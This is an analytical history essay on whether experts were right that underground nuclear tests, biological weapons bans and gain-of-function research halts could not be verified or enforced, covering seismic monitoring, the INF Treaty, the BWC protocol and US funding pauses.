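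The nuclear experiment took place in December 1966, more than three years after governments signed a test ban that did not cover underground tests. Two years earlier, a 5.3-kiloton explosion called Salmon had created a cavity in a salt dome in Mississippi. According to *Sterling revisited*, a later reanalysis of the data, the cavity was roughly a sphere with a radius of 17 metres. In the Sterling shot, scientists set off a 0.38-kiloton device inside it. *Project Sterling. Project manager's report* calls this explosion the first decoupled nuclear explosion. Its signal was about 72 times weaker than that of a tightly packed explosion of the same size.

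Latter was right that a cavity muffles a blast, but the measured effect was about a quarter of his estimate. The test was one small shot in salt, in a cavity made by another bomb, so it could not show how well the method would work elsewhere or for larger bombs.

### Three inspections or seven

Meanwhile, the negotiators argued about inspectors. By March 1959 the talks had stopped, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Geneva Impasse* (1959). The Soviet Union had accepted inspection in principle only seven months earlier, but it wanted a veto over every operation of the control system, including site inspections, and did not want foreigners to staff the stations on its territory.

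The dispute then narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year. In 1960 the Americans asked for 20 a year in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets offered three. The Soviet Union ended the informal halt in testing when it resumed tests in September 1961. At the end of 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year and three unmanned seismic stations. He believed that American scientists and diplomats had told his side this would be enough. The Americans lowered their request to seven but would go no lower.

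How much the difference mattered depended on seismology. Suppose that a government hides five secret tests a year among the events that nobody can identify, and that inspectors choose which events to visit at random. The chance that they visit at least one of the tests is then:

| Unidentified events a year, including the five tests | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 92% |
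| 100 | 14% | 31% |

Real inspectors would have improved on this by going first to the most suspicious events, but a visit might have found nothing, which would have made their results worse. Even the Soviet offer would have been a considerable deterrent if the seismometers left only 20 events unexplained, but if they left 100, the American demand was weak too. Better instruments would have helped the negotiators more than further bargaining over the quota.

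President Kennedy also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. In March 1963 Adrian Fisher, deputy head of the American disarmament agency, defended the government's terms in a newspaper exchange with Senator Thomas Dodd, which the Federation of American Scientists reprinted. Fisher denied that the United States had ever proposed a veto on inspection. In May Dodd co-sponsored a resolution supporting a ban on tests in the atmosphere and under water, which would need no inspectors.

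The governments agreed to roughly that in July 1963, when American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow settled the Limited Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and each country checks the others with its own instruments. The National Security Archive judges the treaty a significant success for public health, because it ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests, but also a failure to achieve the full ban. France and China went on testing above ground for years. The superpowers made underground testing routine, and the development of new weapons continued.

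### What the seismometers picked up

After the Soviet Union broke up, researchers could compare what the West had detected with a fuller record. The National Academy of Sciences counts 340 underground tests at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, between 1961 and 1989. Western seismologists had recognised all but 26 from far away, or about 92%. Most of those they missed had yields below a kiloton, and researchers later found them in the records of stations in Central Asia.

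The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It provides for a monitoring system of more than 300 stations that detect seismic waves and sound and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Only three stations had passed certification by October 2000, but 264 had by February 2011.

Nuclear explosions in India and Pakistan in May 1998 tested the seismic part of the network. More than 60 stations detected India's explosion on 11 May, and a similar number detected Pakistan's on 28 May. India also announced two tests of less than a kiloton on 13 May, but nobody found any signal from them. Any signal must have been at least 500 times smaller than that of 11 May, so either the tests were tiny or they did not happen as announced.

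North Korea's first two tests, in 2006 and 2009, were harder to monitor because they were small. American intelligence estimated the first at less than a kiloton. The National Research Council reports that monitors readily detected, located and identified both. In 2009, however, only the seismic evidence was clear, because no station picked up radioactive material from the test. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s 2009 Nuclear Test* notes that opponents of the 1996 treaty could argue that only such material proves an explosion was nuclear. It adds that nobody can demand an inspection until the treaty is in force. The network also detected North Korea's four later tests, the last of them in September 2017.

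The Academies' two reviews were meant to settle what the United States could rely on. According to the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, the 2002 panel included three former directors of American nuclear weapons laboratories, so it was not a group of disarmament campaigners. The panel found that the network, once complete, would detect ordinary tests in hard rock down to 30 to 60 tons across most of Europe, Asia and North Africa, far below the one kiloton that the network's planners had aimed for. By 2012 the estimates were about 200 tons for distant stations, 20 tons for regional ones, and 5 tons at known test sites under special monitoring arrangements.

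Muffling could allow larger tests to escape detection than these figures suggest. If a cavity weakened the signal by a factor of 72, as in the Sterling shot, a one-kiloton test would look like one of about 14 tons, which is below the regional threshold. A ten-kiloton test would look like one of about 140 tons, which is well above it. The 2002 panel thought that only two methods of hiding a test were plausible: muffling it in a cavity, and disguising it among the blasts at a large mine. It judged that both would be difficult to carry out and would run a significant risk of detection except at very low yields.

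Part of that risk comes from evidence that seismometers don't record. Radioactive gas can leak from a muffled test as easily as from any other, and Russian records show leaks from every underground test at the Arctic site of Novaya Zemlya and from about half of those at Semipalatinsk. Satellites may also photograph the digging. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) quotes the 2012 review's statement that any potential tester "would have to be concerned about being detected". This claim is about deterrence and leaves open whether monitors would catch every test.

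Distinguishing the lowest-yield nuclear tests from earthquakes is still slow. Seismologists took several months to conclude that a tremor of about magnitude 2.5 near Novaya Zemlya on 31 December 1992 was a very small earthquake. Governments might not wait that long during a crisis.

The claim that nobody could detect underground tests is **overturned** for unmuffled explosions of about a kiloton or more. The verdict is **mixed** for smaller or well-muffled tests, because Latter's objection still partly holds for them. It no longer applies to the large tests that worried negotiators in 1959.

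### A ban that is not in force

Despite better detection, the comprehensive ban has not entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify the treaty first. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008) reports that 35 of them had done so by March 2008. Indonesia became the 36th in 2012, but Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which brought the total back to 35. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

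States have nonetheless mostly behaved as though the ban applied. The United States has held no explosive test since 1992, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly held any between 1996, when the treaty opened for signature, and the end of 2025. This restraint is less secure than it would be under a treaty in force. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Within days his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In November President Putin asked officials for proposals on possible preparations for tests.

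In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020 and of using decoupling to hide such tests by muffling their seismic signals. China denied it. The organisation that runs the monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on that date. When the yield is low enough, readings from a distant seismometer can be the same for a muffled test as for no test. On-site inspections might settle the question, but they remain untested under the 1996 treaty because they cannot begin until it is in force.

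### The zero option

The history of the political claim involves a dispute over missiles in Europe. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO responded in 1979 by deciding to base 572 American missiles in Europe while negotiating with Moscow. On 18 November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union gave up all its SS-20s and older SS-4s and SS-5s.

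The idea had come from Europe, and both supporters and opponents doubted that Moscow would agree. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence who distrusted arms control, made it more demanding by including the SS-20s in Asia. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, and his aide Richard Burt wanted a more modest deal that would leave some missiles on both sides. In the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), an American diplomat recalls that people saw the offer as "impossible and ridiculous" and as an attempt to sabotage the talks. He said the United States was trading zero for 1,200 or 1,400, because it had not yet deployed anything.

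The peace movement also distrusted the offer. On the evening of Reagan's speech, Burt joked to the activist Mary Kaldor that the government had taken the idea from her movement's banners. The History News Network, which reports the joke, regards the offer as a way to undercut the protesters and justify the new missiles. Moscow rejected the offer as propaganda.

In early 1983, the case against the offer looked strong. The Kremlin had spent billions of roubles on the SS-20, the pride of its rocket forces, and Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* concluded that the zero option was "simply nonnegotiable". The alternative that looked realistic had also just failed. In July 1982 the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, had sketched a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva. It would have let each side keep some missiles, but both governments rejected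 it.

Four years later Moscow accepted zero missiles on both sides. American missiles had begun arriving in Europe in late 1983. Soviet negotiators walked out at first, but the Soviet Union could now get those missiles removed in exchange for giving up its own. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, also wanted to reduce the cost and danger of the arms race. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 he still insisted that any deal on the missiles include limits on Reagan's plan for defences in space, but he dropped that condition in February 1987. In July he agreed to give up the SS-20s in Asia as well.

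Writers disagree about which of these changes mattered most. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* credits the American deployment, after which "the Soviets folded", and mocks the experts who had called the offer "unrealistic". But the missiles had been arriving for more than a year when Gorbachev took office, and his predecessors had not given in. A new leader might also have refused if there had been no American missiles to bargain over. The two explanations are compatible, since deployment gave the Soviet Union a stronger reason to accept and Gorbachev was willing to act on it.

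The Soviet side also made offers that their drafters did not expect to succeed. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, his spokesman Andrei Grachev later said that the officers who drafted the plan had thought of it much as the Americans had thought of the zero option. A later leader can take up an offer even if its drafters doubted that it would be accepted.

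### Inspectors at the missile plant

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 8 December 1987. It abolished both countries' nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the June 1991 deadline, the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

Soviet resistance to inspection had begun to weaken the year before. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismometers near Semipalatinsk. American seismologists were soon working near a test site that their government had monitored from a distance for 25 years. That September, at a security conference in Stockholm, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection of military exercises.

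The missile treaty went much further. Inspectors checked each side's declared stocks, watched the destruction of missiles and confirmed that the sites had closed. After that, each country could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year to the other's declared sites for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a maximum of 185 in total. American inspectors could also live beside the missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and check what left its gates, and Soviet inspectors could do the same at a plant in Utah.

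In 1963 the two sides had failed to agree on a number of annual inspections between three and seven. The later missile negotiators had a slightly easier task, because visits to declared missile bases reveal less than a right to dig wherever a tremor has been recorded. The Americans also turned out to be reluctant. They had proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but dropped the idea when the Soviets said in 1987 that they would agree, because they did not want Soviet inspectors in sensitive American plants.

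The Soviet Union soon accepted on-site inspection of nuclear tests too. In 1988 American scientists used instruments at the Semipalatinsk test site to measure the yield of a Soviet explosion, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. The measurements helped settle a long argument about whether the Soviet Union had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit set by a 1974 treaty.

The missile treaty lasted 31 years, though its inspections ended, as planned, in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. The Trump administration withdrew from the treaty in August 2019 because of that missile. Experts who doubted that Moscow would keep such an agreement indefinitely can cite this as evidence, but Russia was by then a different state under a different leader, and no inspectors had visited for 18 years.

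The claim that Moscow would never accept intrusive inspection is **overturned**, though it was more accurate for the early 1960s, when Khrushchev offered a few visits a year and refused to allow more. The claim that the zero option was unrealistic is also **overturned**. The experts who made it were right about Leonid Brezhnev's government but wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union would always refuse. Whether a ban on the missiles covered by the zero option could last gets a **mixed** verdict, because the treaty eliminated the missiles it covered and held for three decades before it collapsed.

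## Verifying the ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972, banned germ weapons but provided for no inspectors. Many of the governments that negotiated it doubted that anyone could verify such a ban. By 1987, however, the Soviet Union was willing to let American inspectors live beside one of its missile factories. The convention still has no inspectors, which suggests that the doubters were right, though governments have never tried a standing system of inspection.

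### Small sites and ordinary equipment

The convention bans making biological agents for hostile purposes but permits it for peaceful ones. A vaccine laboratory may grow the same microbe as a weapons programme, so inspectors who find it still have to work out what it is for.

Edward Lacey, a State Department official, described further difficulties at a July 2001 hearing, transcribed in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002). He said that a militarily useful chemical arsenal takes many tons of agent, but a comparable biological one takes only pounds. The equipment fits into a small part of an ordinary building, with no visible sign of it outside. A full list of sites that could produce the agent would include breweries, yogurt makers and many university laboratories.

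Microbes also multiply fast. A bacterium that divides every half hour has about a million descendants after ten hours, so a government can keep a few vials instead of a stockpile. It can also clean up quickly, and Lacey thought the delay in approving an inspection would give a cheating government more than enough time.

James Leonard, who had led the American team that negotiated the convention, disputed part of this at the same hearing. He said that what the nuclear and chemical treaties prohibit also depends on a government's purpose, and that nuclear science and chemistry have peaceful uses too, yet inspectors verify those treaties reasonably well. He agreed that biology was much harder. The pessimists' case therefore depends less on peaceful uses than on how little agent a weapon needs and how many sites could make it.

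### A treaty without inspectors

British officials recognised in 1964 that effective verification might be unachievable, according to Zanders (2006). Britain proposed a ban anyway. In 1968 its diplomats wrote that "strict processes of verification are not possible" and suggested that UN experts investigate complaints instead. Sweden agreed that perfect control was impossible, but still proposed regular reports, challenges to suspected cheats and on-site inspections.

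Britain's 1969 draft treaty included a complaints procedure, under which the UN Secretary-General would investigate alleged attacks. The United States and the Soviet Union left this procedure out of the text they agreed in 1971. That November a British minister told Parliament that the new draft was "the best available compromise in the circumstances" (Hansard, 1971). Under the final treaty, a government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself.

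It is unclear how much of this was due to technical pessimism. Leonard recalled that in 1970 and 1971 he and his colleagues thought verification was impossible. Zanders doubts that negotiators in general considered a ban inherently unverifiable, and points out that most states were not ready to admit foreign inspectors to their laboratories, factories or bases. The Soviet Union was still refusing inspectors for nuclear tests, so a better verification method might not have produced a different treaty. A few researchers did work on verification methods. *The Prevention of CBW*, part of a series by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), mentions two experimental projects.

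### Cheating on a large scale

Leonard's *An Essential First Step* says the Soviet Union vastly enlarged its secret weapons programme while it was negotiating the treaty. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme largely from defectors. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed and declared it over.

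The Soviet case shows that the treaty failed to stop a determined cheat, but it is weaker evidence that inspections would have failed too. The pessimists had imagined a few pounds of agent hidden in an ordinary room. The Soviet programme operated on an industrial scale, so inspectors would have had far more to find.

After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN commission searched Iraq for a large programme, with powers that no ordinary treaty grants. Leonard told the subcommittee that the commission's inspectors found far more material for growing microbes than Iraq could explain. Iraqi officials said somebody had accidentally added a zero to the purchase order. The inspectors exposed the programme, but Zanders notes that even with this access they could never establish that they had accounted for all of it. Leonard himself wrote that a tyranny like Iraq's had "almost total ability" to defeat on-site inspection.

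Visits between Russia, the United States and Britain went worse. They began after the Russian admission and were meant to dispel suspicion about what remained of the Soviet programme. Zanders recounts that Russian visitors to the United States found no sign of a weapons programme, then demanded and got access to a commercial drug plant. Back in Moscow, they claimed to have found evidence of illegal weapons work at the plant. American drug companies remembered the accusation when diplomats later proposed regular visits to their plants.

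### Twenty-one measures

At the treaty's 1991 review conference, nearly all the speakers wanted stronger checks, and nearly all called verification difficult or impossible. The American delegation warned that a weak system could help cheats by creating false confidence, but agreed to a study. A group of government experts known as VEREX met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993.

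The experts examined 21 possible measures, 12 off-site, such as satellite surveillance and monitoring scientific publications, and nine on-site, such as interviewing staff, auditing records and taking samples. For each, they asked how much it would reveal, whether it could distinguish banned from permitted work, what it would cost, and whether it would endanger trade secrets. VEREX (1993) concluded that no single measure could settle whether a state was complying, but that some would strengthen the treaty and certain combinations could do more. For example, inspectors could compare a government's declaration of what a plant makes with the plant's equipment and accounts. The group tried out only five combinations, on paper, because it considered reviewing all of them impractical.

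The experts also heard about two trial inspections, one by Canada and the Netherlands at a large vaccine plant and one by Britain at a small drug plant. The countries involved reported that inspectors had not compromised any commercial secrets. The group's summary includes no finding on the more important question of whether the inspectors could have detected cheating.

When the treaty's members met to discuss the study in 1994, 20 of the 25 opening statements described it as proof that verification was feasible. This overstated the findings, since VEREX had found it hard to assess the feasibility of all 21 measures. The United States supported a binding agreement but objected to calling its purpose "verification", which diplomats soon jokingly called "the V-word".

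VEREX may also have led the later negotiators to focus on the wrong activities. It started with separate lists of measures for development, production and stockpiling, then merged them. Zanders thinks this helps to explain why the negotiators wrote detailed rules for civilian research but hardly any for open-air testing, work on aerosols or filling weapons, activities that have fewer innocent explanations than growing bacteria in a tank.

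### The protocol and its rejection

Negotiations on a protocol, a binding addition to the treaty, began in 1995. In March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text of more than 200 pages. It had three main parts:

- Each government would declare certain sites every year, including its biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and some production plants.
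- Inspectors would visit a random selection of declared sites, and could make further visits to clear up questions about a declaration.
- A government that suspected a breach could request an investigation of any site, declared or not, or of a suspicious outbreak of disease. Other members would vote on the request.

On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that his government could not support the text, even with changes. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001), he said that the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant sites, which opened, closed and moved too often for anyone to keep an accurate list. Governments would declare only some of these sites, and inspectors would visit only some of those declared.

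Suppose that a country has 10,000 sites that could house a secret weapons laboratory, that it declares 500 of them, and that inspectors visit 50 of those each year. If the laboratory is equally likely to be at any of the 10,000 sites, inspectors have a 0.5% chance of visiting it in a given year. If the government puts it at an undeclared site, they have no chance. Mahley added that most visits would be to countries with a lot of biotechnology, and that these countries were the least likely to cheat.

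His other objections were about the harm the protocol could do. Visits could expose trade secrets, and declarations could show an enemy which germs American biodefence researchers were and were not preparing for. He also complained that some governments wanted to use the protocol to abolish export controls on biological equipment. His boldest claim, about feasibility, was that American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not yield useful, accurate or complete information.

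Mahley qualified this at a press conference the same day. He said that investigations of particular suspicions might have some value, though not within this protocol, and that he did not rule out a radically different protocol (Mahley 2001, *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*).

Supporters of Tóth's text replied that the United States was applying the wrong standard. Leonard conceded that no protocol could detect a secret programme with high confidence. But he argued that a government considering such a programme would have to worry that its clean-up had missed a trace or that a defector would tell inspectors where to go. He expected such a government to stay out of the protocol rather than join and try to cheat, and staying out would itself arouse suspicion. More than 40 delegations, including the whole European Union, were ready to proceed on the basis of the text.

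The two sides agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Mahley, who had also represented the Clinton administration, said that American officials had considered the treaty unverifiable ever since 1991. They still negotiated for six years, hoping that a protocol would at least make governments more open. Their technical judgment alone therefore did not require them to reject the text. The Bush administration rejected it because it valued that openness less and gave more weight to the risks.

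### The drug industry

American drug companies had more to lose from visits than most, because a single strain of bacteria can account for a large share of a company's investment. Even so, their trade association accepted some kinds of inspection. In August 2000 it published a joint paper with the Federation of American Scientists in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000). Both groups accepted yearly declarations, investigations of suspected breaches, and "managed access", under which a plant may refuse a request but must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

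The scientists thought visits made without an accusation were essential, while the companies thought them too dangerous to their secrets and reputations. The British and Dutch-Canadian trials suggested that inspectors could protect secrets, but two trials hosted by willing governments were unlikely to reassure a company that remembered the Russian accusation. More trials might have helped. A 1999 American bill proposed a series of them, but Mahley told the subcommittee that no official trials had taken place at American drug companies. Companies were reluctant to volunteer because publishing the results could help their competitors.

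Mahley denied that lobbying had decided the matter, while Zanders thinks the industry's fears reinforced the administration's opposition. Both may be right. If the companies' objections had been the only obstacle, the government could have proposed a protocol without routine visits, since the companies were prepared to accept one.

### Why chemical weapons have inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, provides for both declarations and routine inspections. By July 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, although Syria had used chemical weapons after joining. Tóth's negotiators took it as their model, which Mahley called a serious mistake. The differences he and Lacey described are mostly physical:

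| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Agent needed for a military capability | Many tons | Pounds |
| Sites that could make it | A limited number of plants that handle toxic, corrosive ingredients | Almost any sizeable biological facility |
| Appearance | Recognisable equipment and safety systems | Often none that stands out |
| Meaning of an undeclared site | Suspicious in itself | Little, because most capable sites would be undeclared |

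These differences make it much harder to be sure that a country has no biological weapons, but they matter less when inspectors already have reason to suspect a particular site.

Politics also favoured the chemical treaty. The American chemical industry helped write the treaty's rules on managed access, and Leonard recalled that the elder George Bush had gone to Geneva to tell negotiators he wanted an agreement. Mahley complained that the Clinton administration, by contrast, had left the biological protocol to fairly junior officials, who could not settle disputes between departments.

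### The working group of 2022

After 2001 the treaty's members met regularly but did not resume negotiating inspections. In 2022 they set up a working group to study ways of strengthening the treaty, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. The group failed to adopt its final report, due in December 2025, according to *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), a CBW Events bulletin on the talks.

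By the end of the August 2026 session of talks on the biological weapons ban, officials had marked 93.5% of the draft in green or yellow, with green meaning agreed. The talks were further from producing an inspection system than that figure suggests. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) describes the passages on verification as a list of what future discussions might cover. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding".

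The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five working days left before its mandate expired. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

### Infeasible, or never built?

One could conclude from this history that the pessimists were right. Inspectors in Iraq had extraordinary powers and still could not complete their work, and the visits between Russia and the West led to a new accusation rather than trust. Mahley also told the subcommittee that practice inspections at American government sites had left some of the ambiguities he feared.

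The other reading is that people believed verification was impossible and so never developed the means. Governments signed the treaty and commissioned a joint expert study only 20 years later. That study was done largely on paper, and the country with the strongest doubts ran no official trial inspections at its own drug companies. If so, the judgment helped bring about what it predicted. But disbelief did not stop governments from spending more than six years on a protocol, and in 1971 they also had non-technical reasons to refuse inspectors.

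The political claim that governments would not agree on an inspection system has been **borne out** so far. Evidence from Iraq is **mixed** on the claim that inspectors could not reliably find a secret programme, because inspectors there exposed one but could not account for all of it. Whether routine inspections would deter cheating remains **untested**.

Blind trials would help to separate the two readings. Organisers could have some plants secretly grow a harmless microbe in place of a weapon, leave others alone, and send in inspectors who do not know which is which. Suppose the inspectors suspected 60% of the plants growing the microbe and 5% of the others. At those rates, if they routinely visited 1,000 plants, two of which were violating the ban, they would on average suspect about one violator and 50 innocent plants. If intelligence had narrowed the search to 20 plants, five of them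 violators, they would on average suspect three violators and about one innocent plant. Results like these would show that verification was infeasible as a routine search but feasible for following up suspicions. If inspectors with full access and the best instruments suspected guilty and innocent plants equally often, the pessimists would be right that verification was infeasible for either purpose.

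Researchers could also work out which of the 21 measures would have exposed the known sites of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes. Neither exercise would show whether pessimism had held the technology back. To show that it had, historians would need to find cases where officials turned down research on inspection methods because experts had told them it was hopeless. If the records instead show that governments were determined to keep inspectors out whatever the method, the experts' pessimism made little difference.

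## Moratoria on gain-of-function research

A government can stop research at its own universities without foreign inspectors by no longer paying for the work. The United States has twice stopped funding experiments that might make viruses and other microbes more dangerous, in October 2014 and in May 2025. In January 2012, influenza researchers paused some of their own experiments, much as biologists had paused recombinant DNA work in 1974.

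Opponents of these moratoria have argued that nobody can define the research clearly enough to stop it, that it will move abroad, that privately funded laboratories will carry on, and that a halt will also stop useful work on vaccines and disease surveillance. They are questioning whether a halt would make anyone safer, and can still accept that a government is able to impose one.

### Where the boundary lies

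Taken literally, gain-of-function research includes any work that changes an organism so that it can do something new, such as engineering bacteria to make human insulin, but the dispute is about pathogens. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, defines gain-of-function research as the study of infectious agents or toxins that scientists have altered to make them better at causing disease, spreading or infecting new hosts. Scientists do this work to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines and other defences.

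Experts can still disagree about which experiments this narrower definition covers. Scientists often cannot tell before an experiment whether a change will make a virus more dangerous, so a rule has to rely on their predictions, which differ. They also disagree about how much extra danger should count. A virus that grows better in mice may be no worse for people, and vaccine researchers need animals that the virus can infect. A rule that names particular viruses is clear but misses the rest, while one that names kinds of harm covers every microbe but leaves researchers unsure whether it applies to their work.

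American policy has moved from the first kind of rule to the second:

| Measure | How it worked | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 pause | Researchers agreed to stop | Experiments on how H5N1 bird flu spreads between mammals |
| 2014–17 pause | Government withheld funding | Gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses |
| 2017 framework | Health department reviewed proposals | Work expected to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous |
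| 2024 policy | Institutions and funders would review proposals | Research open to misuse, and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential |
| 2025 order and 2026 policy | Government suspended, then banned, funding | Any biological agent, if the work could lead to one of seven harmful outcomes |

### The bird flu pause

H5N1 rarely infects people, but by 2012 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, announced that they had made versions of the virus that could pass between mammals. After an outcry, 39 influenza researchers, including both team leaders, promised in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the American government issued new policies in February 2013, a month after the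 pause ended.

No violation of the pause is known, although nobody was checking. The pause had the same advantages as the one in 1974, since the field was small and the people best placed to break the agreement had signed it. It was also easy to define because it covered one property of one virus.

The pause had less effect on the experiments that had already caused the alarm. An American advisory board asked journals to leave out details of the two studies but later changed its mind, and the journals published both in full in 2012.

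The way the pause ended supports part of the argument that research will go on elsewhere. When the signers lifted it in January 2013, they said work could resume in countries that had settled the conditions for it, while laboratories in the United States, and those abroad with US funding, were to wait for new rules.

### Twenty-one projects

In the summer of 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). That October, the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and asked scientists with other funding to pause voluntarily.

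NIH halted 21 projects and later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina, one of the scientists affected, had been developing mice for studying MERS and testing treatments. Critics could cite his case as a good example of useful work that a halt had stopped. NIH also showed that it could correct such a mistake by allowing MERS work of this kind to resume.

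Other projects were never on the list. In 2016 NIH managers flagged a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology on bat coronaviruses. According to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, the managers and a review committee decided that the work fell outside the pause. U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns against this kind of research, presents the decision as a failure of oversight. NIH officials later defended their reading of the rules before Congress. The dispute remains unsettled, partly because the two sides use different definitions.

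NIH decided that almost half of the projects it had stopped should continue, while its critics thought it should have stopped at least one that it had allowed. Officials clearly needed considerable judgment to apply this definition, though neither fact shows that a definition is impossible.

### Review in place of a halt

In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began reviewing risky proposals instead. Funding agencies were to refer any proposal they expected to create or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, and a panel would advise whether to fund it. In its first few years the panel reviewed a handful of projects. In 2018 it approved influenza work by Kawaoka and Fouchier that the government had halted in 2014.

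GAO, Congress's auditor, found that HHS reviewers generally assess the danger of both the pathogen and the experiment, then judge whether the proposed precautions are adequate. If they are not, HHS can refuse funding. But GAO also found that HHS does not always tell the public key facts about these reviews. GAO recommended that HHS publish the review outcomes and the total number of higher-risk projects it supports, and lists that recommendation as still open. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether few projects are reviewed because little dangerous work exists or because agencies refer too little of it.

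The White House wrote stricter rules in May 2024 in response to the Covid-19 pandemic and suspicion about American-funded work in Wuhan. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, says that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists.

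Two experts with different priorities both welcomed the policy, with reservations. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter control, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he would give it an A minus because it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the reviews. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins who worries more about impeding useful research, said that the rules' success would depend on how officials interpreted them. Their reactions are good evidence that officials can write a definition acceptable to both camps. They don't show whether reviewers could have applied it consistently, and reviewers hardly had the chance to try.

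### The order of May 2025

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), directing officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. Until then, agencies were to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order defined this as research that could have significant consequences for society and that was meant to achieve, or did achieve, any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment.

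According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), NIH announced within two days that it would reject new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. In June it ended its support for such projects by foreign organisations in "countries of concern", such as China, or in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the other projects.

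Choosing the projects was harder. Staff at the NIH institute that funds infectious disease research listed projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged did not qualify. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH says that the staff should not have made that judgment, and that its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

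At least 22 of the more than 40 suspended awards concerned tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and HIV. The group cites a *Washington Post* report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers considered safe. Drug resistance is a central problem in treating tuberculosis and also one of the seven outcomes, so a broad list could easily include such work. But the disease spreads slowly and is usually curable, which makes it an odd main target for a policy meant to prevent pandemics. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reports that the suspensions also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to pathogens.

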